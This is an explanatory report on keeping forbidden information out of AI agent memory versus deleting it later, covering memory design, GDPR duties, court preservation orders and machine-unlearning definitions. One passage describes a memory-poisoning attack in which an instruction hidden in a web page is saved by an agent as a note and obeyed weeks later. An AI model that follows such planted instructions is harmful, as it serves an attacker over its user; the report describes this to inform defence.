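# Preventing AI agents from storing forbidden information compared with deleting it afterwards

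## What an AI agent stores and where storage can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as web search, a calendar or a code editor. Many agents now also keep notes between sessions about their work and the people they work for. Agents sometimes handle forbidden information, which is information that a law, a user, an owner or a safety rule prohibits them from keeping.

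Developers can handle forbidden information in two ways. An intake filter blocks, redacts or replaces an item before software writes it to memory or uses it in training. Post hoc deletion removes the item afterwards. If the model itself was trained on the item, deletion takes the form of machine unlearning, which changes the model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on that item. Comparing the two approaches requires knowing what an agent stores and in how many places.

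### Context window, memory and weights

A language model on its own keeps nothing between requests. It reads the text in its context window, which is all the text it can take in at one time, and produces an answer. Rijo (2026) explains in *Agent memory* that everything that looks like remembering comes from systems built around the model. Within a session, the surrounding software sends the conversation so far along with each new message. When the session ends, the window empties. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a larger window improves recall within a session but carries nothing over to the next one.

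Persistent memory is text or data stored outside the model that software reads back into the context window in later sessions. It can be as simple as the directory described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, where the model Claude can create, read, update and delete files. Consumer assistants draw on more sources. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists sources that can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

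A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they hold what the model has learned. Ordinary use does not change them, so a user's information enters the weights only if a company trains on the user's chats. OpenAI may train on the chats and remembered information of personal accounts unless the user turns that setting off. Du (2026) explains in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* why most deployed agents keep their memory outside the weights. Nobody can locate a particular fact in a model, such as a user's birthday, so facts stored there are hard to audit or delete, and adding each new one would require another round of training.

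AI agents keep memory mostly to avoid repeating work. Du gives the example of a debugging assistant that, without memory, re-reads the same documentation every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Du also cites MemoryArena, a benchmark whose tasks run over several dependent sessions, where replacing an active memory system with a long context window alone cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%. Anthropic reported a smaller gain in September 2025. On an internal test of multi-step search, a memory tool combined with context editing (automatically clearing old material from the context window) improved performance by 39% over the baseline. Context editing alone improved it by 29%, so the memory tool added only about ten points. The test did not measure continuity with one person over months.

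The evidence that memory helps users comes mainly from the companies' own demonstrations. In OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post of June 2026, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash control on an underwater camera. Without memory, ChatGPT returns a generic checklist; with memory, it names the part that fits this user's camera and housing. OpenAI picked the example, so it shows what memory is for but not how often it helps. Still, the benefit is real enough that storing nothing would make an agent less useful.

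### The memory cycle

Du describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. In a typical system the loop has five steps.

The system first writes memories. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes this step in mem0, an open-source memory layer. The software finds older memories related to the new messages and shows both to a language model, which writes new entries, such as a fact about the user or a correction to an older fact. Users sometimes ask for this, but the system often does it unprompted. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) found that ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories in the study without being asked.

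The next stage is summarising, in which software condenses a session or a day into a paragraph and later combines several paragraphs into a profile. This drops details, sometimes ones that should have been kept. Du warns that a rare but critical instruction, such as never to call the production database directly, tends to vanish by about the third round of compression. However, summarising can't be relied on to remove a secret.

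Then the system computes an embedding of each entry, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores it in an index. The index lets the system find entries by meaning, so in Rijo's example a search for "budget pacing" finds a note about "daily spend limits". Ameur and colleagues cite earlier work showing that much of the original text can be recovered from embeddings, so they are not anonymous even though people can't read them.

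When a new task arrives, the retrieval step searches the index and copies the best matches into the context window. The model reads those matches along with the task, then answers or acts through a tool. Its answer is added to the chat log, which is used in the next round of writing to memory.

Much of a memory store is text that no user typed, because the agent's output becomes part of its later input. When Ameur and colleagues ran a memory-writing model over LoCoMo, a set of long test conversations, it produced 967 memories from 2,795 conversational turns. They distinguish source records from derived records. A source record is the stored message, tool result or document in which information first arrived. A derived record is anything the system produced from other records, such as a summary, a profile entry, an embedding or a reply. Tracing a derived record back to its source requires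 a log of which records came from which others, called provenance.

### One diagnosis, eight places

Suppose Dana writes to her AI assistant: "My doctor says I have epilepsy. Please move Thursday's meetings and find me a neurologist near the office." She never mentions the diagnosis again, but by the end of the month it may be stored in all of the following places.

| Place | What it may hold | Kind of record |
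|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Dana's message, word for word | Source |
| Extracted fact | "Dana has epilepsy" | Derived |
| Session summary | A line about the diagnosis among notes on Dana's week | Derived, from the whole session |
| Embedding | Number lists for the message, the fact and the summary | Derived |
| Later replies | Travel advice that mentions epilepsy, three weeks on | Derived, and input to later memories |
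| Tool calls | A search for epilepsy specialists; a calendar entry | Derived, and partly outside the system |
| Backups | Last night's copy of the whole store | Copies of both kinds |
| Weights | Whatever trace training on the chat left behind | Derived |

Although the example is invented, real systems do store information in these places. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and that they may also have to look for the same detail in the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The company also notes that memory can shape the wording of web searches, which is one way a detail can leave the system. Within the database itself, deleted rows remain in free pages. Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0 version 2.2.1 and found that its delete operation copies the deleted memory's text into a history table.

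Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets in conversations and had a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, write the memory. The model copied the exact secret into a derived record in 14 cases and at least the topic in 22. Copying is therefore common but not certain, which makes cleanup harder because each case needs checking.

Some residue (forbidden information that someone can still recover after a deletion) can be inferred from other records even when no copy of it remains. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies secrets that ordinary records reveal only in combination. For Dana's epilepsy, those records might be a recurring appointment at a neurology clinic, a question about how long one must stop driving after a seizure, and a reminder to take tablets at eight. Neither a filter that inspects one message at a time nor a deletion tool that searches for "epilepsy" would reliably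 catch the combination.

### What makes information forbidden

Whether an agent may keep a piece of information rarely depends on its content alone. Somebody has to forbid keeping it, and the reasons for doing so differ enough to separate into five kinds.

Dana's diagnosis is health data, a kind of personal data that privacy law protects with particular duties. With a third party's secret, the person with most to lose is not in the conversation. For example, a lawyer might paste in the terms of a client's unannounced merger to get a summary, and the client would never learn that an assistant now stores them. With a password, such as the door code 74200 that a user tells her assistant in Ameur and colleagues' running example, the danger lies in storing the exact string. A paraphrase ("Alice has a new door code") does little harm.

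Dangerous technical knowledge, such as a working method for making a pathogen spread more easily, is covered by a developer's safety rule and need not be about any particular person. Models usually learn it in training rather than from a user, so it is usually stored in the weights. The remaining kind of forbidden information is the planted instruction. An attacker hides a line in a web page, such as an instruction to always recommend one seller. The agent reads the page during a normal task, saves the line as if it were a useful note, and follows it weeks later. Lin and colleagues stress that the agent is no longer viewing the original page by then, so a check on any single session misses either the saving of the instruction or its later use. The harm comes from the agent following the note, whether or not anyone else ever reads it.

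Whether a fact is forbidden can also depend on the user's choice. According to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude does not save health, religious beliefs, politics and similar topics to memory by default, but users can switch them on. Claude could therefore save Dana's epilepsy only if she allowed it to save health topics. Whatever the user chooses, Claude does not save criminal history, immigration status, government ID numbers such as Dana's social security number, or anything that breaks Anthropic's usage policy.

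### Four points of control

Surveys divide the life of a memory into many stages; Lin and colleagues use six. Comparing prevention with deletion requires only four: intake, maintenance of the store, retrieval, and deletion.

At intake, a rule, a classifier or the agent's own model screens an item before it is stored. Anthropic tells developers that Claude will usually refuse to write sensitive information into memory files, and suggests that they may want to add stricter validation. If the screen catches Dana's message, the extracted fact, the summary line and their embeddings are never created. The chat log still records the message unless a separate rule covers it, and new derived records can be made from that log. OpenAI warns that if a user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from old chats.

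Maintenance covers changes to stored entries, including merging, correction and expiry. An expiry date limits how long forbidden information stays in the store if a filter misses it. But maintenance can also spread that information, as when a weekly merge copies the diagnosis from Monday's summary into a permanent profile.

A control at retrieval leaves the record in storage but keeps it out of the context window. ChatGPT's option "Don't mention this again" is close to this. OpenAI states that it reduces future references and does not delete the original source. The result may look like forgetting to Dana, but someone who steals the database would still get the record.

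Deletion has to cover the most places. Du says it must remove data from every tier, including index entries and backup snapshots, and that the result must be auditable. Du considers machine unlearning the only way to remove data from the weights, and judged it in March 2026 to be far from ready for production. Legal obligations can also limit deletion. For example, OpenAI deletes chats subject to its retention rules and legal obligations.

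Some of these points have been studied much more than others. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) sorted 435 works by the stages each one covers. Retrieval was covered in 269 and writing in 200, but validating an entry before the agent relies on it was covered in only 87, and forgetting in 66.

### Judging early or searching late

An intake filter blocks information before anyone knows whether it will be needed. On that Monday, nobody can tell whether Dana will ask in spring about a medicine that is risky for people with epilepsy. If she does, the missing note could lead to her being harmed. Du makes the same point with a drug allergy, the mention of which a casual chat assistant can miss but a medical agent must not. Anthropic illustrates the drawback of its own default filter with a milder example, a gluten allergy that the user has to explain again before every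 meal plan. Ding and colleagues found no widely used criterion for what an agent should store or discard, so each developer sets the threshold more or less by hand. Wrongly blocked items are also hard to count because no record of them remains.

Deletion is better informed than prevention, because by then Dana has said what she wants removed. But Ameur and colleagues name three things that no storage scheme can reach: what the weights already know, the same information arriving in another message, and anything that left the system before the request. Deletion can also remove too much. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), which describes a chat system that tracks the messages behind each reply, notes that removing one message may mean removing an entire summary that drew on it, including its harmless content. Deletion also doesn't undo what happened while the information was stored,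 such as a search query or a theft.

Whether to block information or delete it later therefore depends on the kind of information. A door code has a recognisable form and will be of little use to the assistant next month, so there is a strong case for blocking it at intake. An allergy is worth keeping until the user objects. Planted instructions are of no use to the user, which is a reason to block them, but attackers write them to look like ordinary notes. Even a developer who plans to rely on deletion needs the system to record each note's provenance when it writes the note, because it cannot reliably reconstruct that record later.

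## What privacy law and privacy by design require

When an agent's notes concern people, privacy law settles part of the choice between blocking information and deleting it later. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, imposes both preventive and deletion duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For a consumer assistant, that is usually the company that offers it. The preventive duties grew out of an older idea called privacy by design.

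### From seven principles to Article 25

Ann Cavoukian, Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner from 1997 to 2014, developed privacy by design in the 1990s and published it as seven principles in 2009. The first is that organisations should prevent privacy harms rather than remedy them. The second is that privacy should be the default, so that people are protected even if they never change a setting, and the third is that it should be built into the system from the start. The fourth is that privacy need not reduce functionality. The last three are security from collection to destruction, openness to outside checks, and respect for the user's interests. In October 2010, the world's privacy commissioners met in Jerusalem and adopted a resolution recognising privacy by design as an essential component of privacy protection.

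Article 25 of the GDPR made a version of this binding. Its first paragraph requires controllers to adopt technical and organisational measures, such as pseudonymisation, that put data protection principles, such as data minimisation, into effect. They must do this both when they choose how to process data and while they process it, but they may take account of cost and the state of the art. The second paragraph doesn't mention cost. It requires controllers, by default, to process only the personal data needed for each specific purpose, which limits how much they collect, how long they store it and who can access it. If an assistant creates memories unprompted, the controller must therefore be able to name the purpose that each one serves.

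### Can engineers use the principles?

Many engineers and lawyers have found Cavoukian's principles too vague to build from. Ira Rubinstein and Nathaniel Good judged them more aspirational than practical in a 2013 study of privacy failures at Google and Facebook. An instruction to be user-centric does little to help a developer decide whether the software should ever write "Dana has epilepsy." The fourth principle is the least helpful here because it assumes that privacy need not conflict with other goals, and that conflict is what makes a drug allergy hard to handle.

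Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz extended this criticism in *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011). They pointed out that several of the principles use the phrase "privacy by design" in their own explanation, so a company could collect everything, add a notice and some settings, and claim to have complied. They proposed making data minimisation the core, with every design starting from what the system has to do and the least data it needs to do it. Only then should engineers model attackers, weigh the remaining security needs and build.

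"Engineering Privacy by Design" describes two cases. In the first, a government wants to count signatures on an electronic petition. Instead of collecting names, the system lets citizens prove cryptographically that they may sign and have not already signed, without revealing who they are. In the second, a box in the car calculates the road toll and sends the toll company the total instead of every position. It also sends cryptographic commitments (sealed values the driver can't alter later), which the company can compare with occasional roadside checks. In both cases the organisation never receives the sensitive record, so it doesn't have to delete it later.

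The 2015 follow-up, "Engineering Privacy by Design Reloaded", acknowledges that "data minimisation" is a slightly misleading name, since the box in the car still records every trip. The design minimises risk and the need to trust the company. The paper splits the idea into separate aims of reducing collection, disclosure, replication, centralisation, linkability and retention. These aims suit agent memory better than the single term. Dana's assistant might need her diagnosis for an afternoon but have no reason to copy it into a summary, an embedding and a permanent profile.

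Minimisation does give engineers something to build, but it only works if the purpose is narrow. A toll company needs one number a month, whereas a general assistant exists to help with whatever comes up, and almost any information might be useful for that. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), by the French data protection regulator, CNIL, and the country's AI and Digital Council (CIANum), an advisory body, notes that agents draw on emails, browsing history and files, sometimes to anticipate what the user will want, and that it is not always easy to show that all of this data is necessary. Gürses, Troncoso and Diaz seem right that minimisation should be the core of privacy by design, but developers of general agents still have the hard task of dividing "being helpful" into purposes specific enough to judge whether a memory is necessary.

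### Duties to prevent and duties to remove

Article 25 requires controllers to build in the principles in Article 5. Data minimisation limits personal data to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. Storage limitation forbids keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires. The assistant doesn't need Dana's diagnosis to move her Thursday meetings. It needs something close to the diagnosis to find her a neurologist, but only until she has booked an appointment. If the assistant keeps the diagnosis into the next month, the controller needs a further purpose and a legal basis for it.

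Article 9 is stricter: it prohibits processing special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is the exception most likely to fit a consumer assistant, but it has to come from the person the data describes. Dana can consent to her assistant remembering her epilepsy, but only her brother can consent to it remembering his depression, which she mentions while planning a family visit.

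Two rulings of the EU Court of Justice widen the prohibition. In 2022, in a case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the court held that Article 9 also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly, such as a spouse's name that discloses someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, Dana's recurring appointments at a neurology clinic could qualify, although no message contains the word "epilepsy". In 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, the court added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. A keyword filter would therefore be inadequate legally as well as technically.

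Article 17, the right to erasure, covers removal. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) sets out six grounds on which a person can demand erasure. (The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together Europe's national privacy regulators.) For example, the data may no longer be necessary, the person may have withdrawn consent and left no other legal ground for processing the data, or the controller may have processed the data unlawfully. The right has five exceptions, including freedom of expression, legal obligations and legal claims.

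These grounds show why the law needs both prevention and deletion. If the controller had no right to store Dana's diagnosis on Monday, deleting it on Friday ends the infringement but doesn't make the four days of storage lawful. But if Dana consented on Monday and withdrew her consent in the spring, even a perfect filter would have allowed the diagnosis to be stored. The GDPR leaves much forbidden information to other rules. It doesn't cover a method for making a pathogen more transmissible, and it protects the terms of a merger only so far as they relate to identifiable people.

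### Regulators on models, backups and agents

European regulators had to decide whether the GDPR applies to a model's weights. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a large language model stores no personal data because it holds only numerical relations between fragments of words. The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common position. In December, the board's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and that authorities must assess each claim of anonymity individually. According to Global Relay's *EDPB opinion on AI models and use of personal data*, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify, directly or indirectly, the people whose data went into it, and very unlikely that anyone could extract such data by querying it.

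If a model passes, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself. If it fails, its weights hold personal data, and the duties to minimise and erase extend to them. Under the opinion, if a developer trained a model on data it had no right to use, an authority may order it to erase part of the dataset or, where proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. The board excluded special categories of data and data protection by design from the opinion, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, which are the two subjects that matter most for a note about someone's epilepsy.

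The EDPB's report on erasure, adopted in February 2026, covers organisations in general rather than AI companies, but it shows how well deletion works in ordinary databases. Thirty-two authorities questioned controllers during 2025, and 764 controllers answered. The board rated their overall compliance "average". That rating is rough and could well be too high, because the authorities chose whom to ask and most relied on written answers.

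Half of the responding authorities were concerned about backups. Many controllers had no procedure for applying erasure requests to their backups and waited for a newer copy to overwrite the old one. Some replaced the person's data with random characters. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup is not always advisable, because a company needs an intact copy after a ransomware attack. If a company leaves a backup unedited, the EDPB expects it to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. The EDPB does not specify in the report how long a controller may take before its delay becomes "undue", but it is considering guidance on that.

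The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the fines cited in the report are much smaller: €75,000 for a Finnish parking company, which a court cut to €70,000, and €6,000 in a Dutch case for ignoring removal requests. One authority found that in most of the complaints it received, the controller could lawfully refuse to delete the data. The right to erasure is therefore weaker in practice than its name suggests, and someone who relies on it has already lost control of the data.

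In their note, which Norton Rose Fulbright's *The French national data protection authority and the AI and Digital Council* dates to 20 July 2026, CNIL and CIANum warn that persistent memory lets agents build very precise profiles and puts users at risk of losing control over their data. In a system of several agents, each may keep its own memory, and some share one, so it is hard to establish what the system has retained, for how long, and which company should answer a request. In their example, a user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder she shares with an agent may have no good way to check that its contents are gone from every memory, and the agent may keep using them.

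Most of the remedies the note proposes act before or during storage. Each agent should have a separate memory with no automatic access to the others. Developers could limit the size of memories and let entries expire. Users should be able to choose which data an agent can reach, especially when the data are sensitive, and to see afterwards which data, agents and outside services a task involved. The note also recommends filters, but for stopping abusive requests rather than keeping health data out of memory, so it gives little guidance on the intake filters this report compares with deletion.

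The note creates no new duties. Dastra, a French company that sells privacy compliance software, calls the note exploratory in its newsletter. CNIL and CIANum write that the problem is not yet solved and that their proposals are still unproven. The note confirms that agents remain fully subject to the GDPR, and it suggests where a regulator expects deletion to fail.

### Data with the names replaced

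A developer might try to avoid these duties by storing placeholders, so that the memory reads "PERSON_1 has epilepsy". The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation if someone can still connect the record to a person by using separately kept information, such as a table that matches PERSON_1 to Dana. Whether the result is still personal data depends on who holds it, as the Court of Justice explained in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025.

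The case arose from the 2017 failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the key linking codes to names. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte might receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but the EU's General Court sided with the SRB in 2023.

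The Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It held that a personal opinion relates to the person who expresses it, so no further analysis of its content or purpose is needed. It also held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If a recipient has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned, the data may not be personal in the recipient's hands. But the controller's duty to inform people of the recipients of their data applies when it collects the data, and must be judged from the controller's position. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it should have told them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

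The ruling limits the legal effect of placeholders in agent memory. A company that stores "PERSON_1 has epilepsy" under Dana's account still holds personal data about Dana, even if it destroys the table matching placeholders to names, because the account identifies her. The text may not be personal data for an outside model provider that receives it without the account or the table, but mentions of a neurologist near a particular office, a cancelled meeting and a travel date could together identify her. If the provider passes the text to someone who can identify her, it is personal data for that recipient.

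Placeholders also do not satisfy a request for erasure. The EDPB found that some controllers responded to such requests with basic pseudonymisation or partial masking, and wrote that this would not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion. True anonymisation can meet them. According to Dastra, the board's July 2026 guidance on anonymisation uses three criteria: nobody should be able to single a person out, link records about them, or infer information about them. All three would be hard to meet for personal memory, since an assistant remembers things in order to connect them to one user. Placeholders are still a useful safeguard, and Article 25 mentions pseudonymisation by name, but a company that uses them usually keeps its other duties.

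### Changes under negotiation in December 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving this boundary through its data omnibus, a package of amendments. The package would have added to the GDPR what Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) calls a more "relative" concept of personal data, under which information is personal only for a holder who can identify the person. The Commission said this followed the court's case law. The EDPB and the EDPS disagreed, and the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

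The member states rejected the new definition in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. It would also make AI training easier. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) explains that companies could train on personal data, even without pseudonymisation, where they have a "legitimate interest", while people would keep a right to object. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who founded the group, calls the plan a "digital expropriation of Europeans" and argues that AI companies' profits would typically override the right to privacy.

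Another part of the package, on sensitive data, is the closest EU legislators have come to ranking prevention and deletion for AI. In a note, the Council of the EU asked member states for their views on a new exception to the Article 9 prohibition. The Commission's draft of the exception would cover special-category data that remain in an AI system despite efforts to keep them out. Developers would first have to take measures to avoid collecting such data, and then remove any they found in a dataset or in the model. If removal would take disproportionate effort, they would instead have to prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. This last option would be a considerable legal concession, since the information would stay in the model's weights.

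None of this is law yet. Rudl reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and final negotiations can begin only after that. The package is separate from the AI omnibus, on which negotiators reached a provisional deal in May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026) reports that Parliament voted in late November on another bill that amends the GDPR, Omnibus IV. It extends relief for small businesses to somewhat larger ones. The Commission's proposal for that bill changed the GDPR's provisions on record-keeping, codes of conduct and certification, but not Articles 5, 9, 17 or 25. As of early December 2026, the duties to minimise data, limit its storage and erase it are therefore the same as in 2018.

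### American orders to delete models

The United States has no general privacy statute like the GDPR, but its Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its powers against unfair and deceptive business practices to make companies delete models as well as data. It first did so in 2019, when it ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy the Facebook data the company had obtained by deception and any algorithms derived from that data.

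The case closest to agent memory is the FTC's case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them indefinitely, and that it used customers' photos to develop face recognition without properly obtaining their consent. Under a settlement announced in January 2021, Everalbum had to delete the photos of deactivated users, the face embeddings it had made without consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to similar terms and paid $1.5 million over an app that had collected children's data without parental permission.

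These orders cover both the source data and whatever the company derived from it. Because the company must destroy the whole model, nobody has to determine whether a photo's influence can be removed from it. This gives companies a strong incentive to filter data early. However, the models in these cases were specialised, and the companies settled rather than contest the remedy in court. Destroying a general-purpose model over a small share of its training data would cost far more, so a company would have more reason to contest the order. The EDPB's insistence on proportionality suggests that a European authority would also hesitate to order this.

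### The order to preserve deleted chats

On 13 May 2025, by contrast, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. The *New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York, and argued that deleted chats might contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

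The legal hold covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with most customers of OpenAI's API. OpenAI ordinarily erased deleted chats and temporary chats within 30 days. If Dana had deleted her message about epilepsy that June, it would have disappeared from her screen but stayed on a server. She was not a party to the lawsuit and could not have prevented this.

The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside and continue preserving chats from certain accounts that the publishers identified. Separately, Wang ordered OpenAI in November to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. Those conversations dated from before the hold,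 so a court can also order a company to hand over chats it stored without one.

European law would not necessarily have protected such data. Article 17 of the GDPR allows a controller to refuse erasure because of a legal obligation, but the obligation must come from EU or member state law, so an American order does not qualify by itself. A controller could still invoke the separate exception for establishing, exercising or defending legal claims. Regulators and courts would have to decide how far that exception applies when the data concerns millions of people who have no part in the dispute.

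The preservation order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers, although OpenAI stored their chats. Another judge could decide to include such customers. The order also didn't affect customers with a zero data retention agreement, because OpenAI kept no logs of their requests and so had nothing to preserve. Only this second protection holds whatever a court decides about existing records. A deletion feature can't provide it because a legal hold requires the company to stop deleting data.

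Even so, a court can sometimes require a company to start recording. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered the operators of TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site, to preserve data about visitors' requests that passed briefly through their server's working memory, although they had switched logging off. Such an order cannot recover data that passed through earlier and was never stored. An agent that works across sessions, however, has to keep its notes somewhere. If a business uses a model under zero retention but stores the agent's memory on its own servers, the provider keeps no copy, but a court can still order the business to preserve its own.

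## What counts as forgetting: formal definitions

The GDPR requires controllers to erase personal data, but it doesn't define erasure for a trained model or an agent's memory. In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) asked how even an honest company could know whether its deletion procedure works. Most formal definitions compare the system after deletion with a never-exposed comparator, an otherwise identical system that never received the information. Deletion succeeds if nobody can tell the two apart. The definitions differ in how closely the systems must match and in what the person comparing them may see.

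### Exact unlearning

*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) begins with an email from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. Researchers could delete those participants' rows from their files, but they had already trained thousands of classifiers on the collection.

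Let A be the training algorithm, D the dataset, and D₋ᵢ the same dataset without record i. A deletion operation R takes the dataset, the trained model and the number of the record, and returns a new model. It achieves exact deletion if

R(D, A(D), i) =_d A(D₋ᵢ),

where =_d means that both sides have the same probability distribution. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. The software starts from random weights and shuffles the examples, so two runs on the same data give different models, and there is no single retrained model to match. Every possible model must instead be as likely to result from deletion as from training without the record. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) still defines exact unlearning this way, for a whole forget set (the data to be unlearned) rather than one record.

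Retraining from scratch on everything else always meets this standard, so the difficulty is the amount of computation required. Very simple models require little. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an average. Suppose the model is the average age of four patients, 40, and a patient aged 46 withdraws. Multiplying 40 by four, subtracting 46 and dividing by three gives 38, exactly the average the hospital would have computed without that patient. Nobody knows how to do a comparable subtraction for a neural network, because each training step depends on all the earlier ones.

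Exact deletion also protects privacy less than it may seem to. Ginart and colleagues note that even an algorithm that publishes its entire dataset can satisfy the definition, because the deleted record is left out of the next publication while everyone else's records remain exposed.

### Approximate unlearning

If retraining costs too much, a company can aim for a model that is merely hard to distinguish from a retrained one. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, made this precise. Their removal mechanism M satisfies ε-certified removal of a record x if, for every set T of possible models,

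e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D without x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε.

T stands for any test an observer might run. For example, T could be all the models that complete "Dana has" with "epilepsy". Suppose 10% of models trained without Dana's chat would do so. With ε = 0.1, the share of models that do so after removal must lie between about 9% and 11%. With ε = 1, it can lie between about 4% and 27%. A looser version, (ε, δ)-certified removal, allows each probability to exceed e^ε times the other by a small amount δ, which covers rare cases where the limit on the ratio fails.

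Guo and colleagues show why it isn't enough to require that the new weights be numerically close to retrained ones, though that would be simpler. In their example, a linear model has a separate weight for each training record, and that weight is zero unless the record was in the data. A removal method that shrinks the weight to 0.001 gets very close to the retrained model, but anyone who sees a nonzero weight knows the record was there.

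Their own method therefore has two parts. During training, it adds a random term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. When someone asks for deletion, it uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how far the weights would have moved without the record, and shifts them by that amount. The estimate leaves a small error, which the random term hides. The bound on that error grows in proportion to the number of removals, so the protection eventually runs out unless the company retrains. The method also works only if the company added the random term before anyone asked for deletion. The proof covers linear models such as logistic regression, but not large language models, which are far from linear.

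Sekhari and colleagues use the same inequality with a different comparison. They run the unlearning algorithm once with records to delete and once with none, and compare the results, so the original training needs no added noise. They also define deletion capacity as the number of records a company can remove before the model's error on new data exceeds the best achievable error by more than 0.01. For n records, d parameters and convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no misleading local dips), their method can remove on the order of n/d^(1/4) records. A method that ignores which records are being deleted can remove about n/d^(1/2). With 10,000 parameters, and leaving constants and logarithms aside, their method can remove a tenth of the data, while the other can remove a hundredth.

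Differential privacy ignores which records are leaving and applies nearly the same inequality before anyone requests a deletion. It requires that adding or removing any single record barely change the distribution of trained models. Guo and colleagues point out that if training meets this condition, the company can respond to a deletion request by leaving the model unchanged. For weights, differential privacy is therefore a form of prevention, though it limits a record's influence instead of keeping the record out. It usually reduces accuracy, and it protects single records, whereas a user usually wants a fact forgotten. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) explain in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* that if one fact affects k records, the standard conversion weakens the guarantee from ε to kε. If Dana's diagnosis appears in eight training records and ε is 0.5 for each, the permitted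 ratio rises from about 1.6 to about 55.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) rejects differential privacy as a substitute for deletion. It argues that a forgotten record should have no influence at all, which would require setting ε to zero and would stop the model from learning anything. This is right by definition, but with a small ε, any observer would find it nearly impossible to notice the difference. Large values of ε are the practical danger. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung et al., 2021) warns that a company could advertise a deletion guarantee whose parameters make it almost meaningless, and recommends that companies always publish the parameters with the claim.

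### How SISA makes exact removal cheaper

Bourtoule and colleagues kept the exact standard but reduced the amount of retraining with a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training).

1. The company divides the training data into separate parts called shards, so that each record belongs to only one.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange no information during training.
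3. Within a shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the weights before adding each new slice.
4. When a question arrives, all the models answer it and the system combines their answers, for example by majority vote.

To remove a record, the company finds the shard and slice that contain it, reloads the copy of the model saved before training on that slice, and retrains from there without the record. The other models stay as they are because their training data did not include the record.

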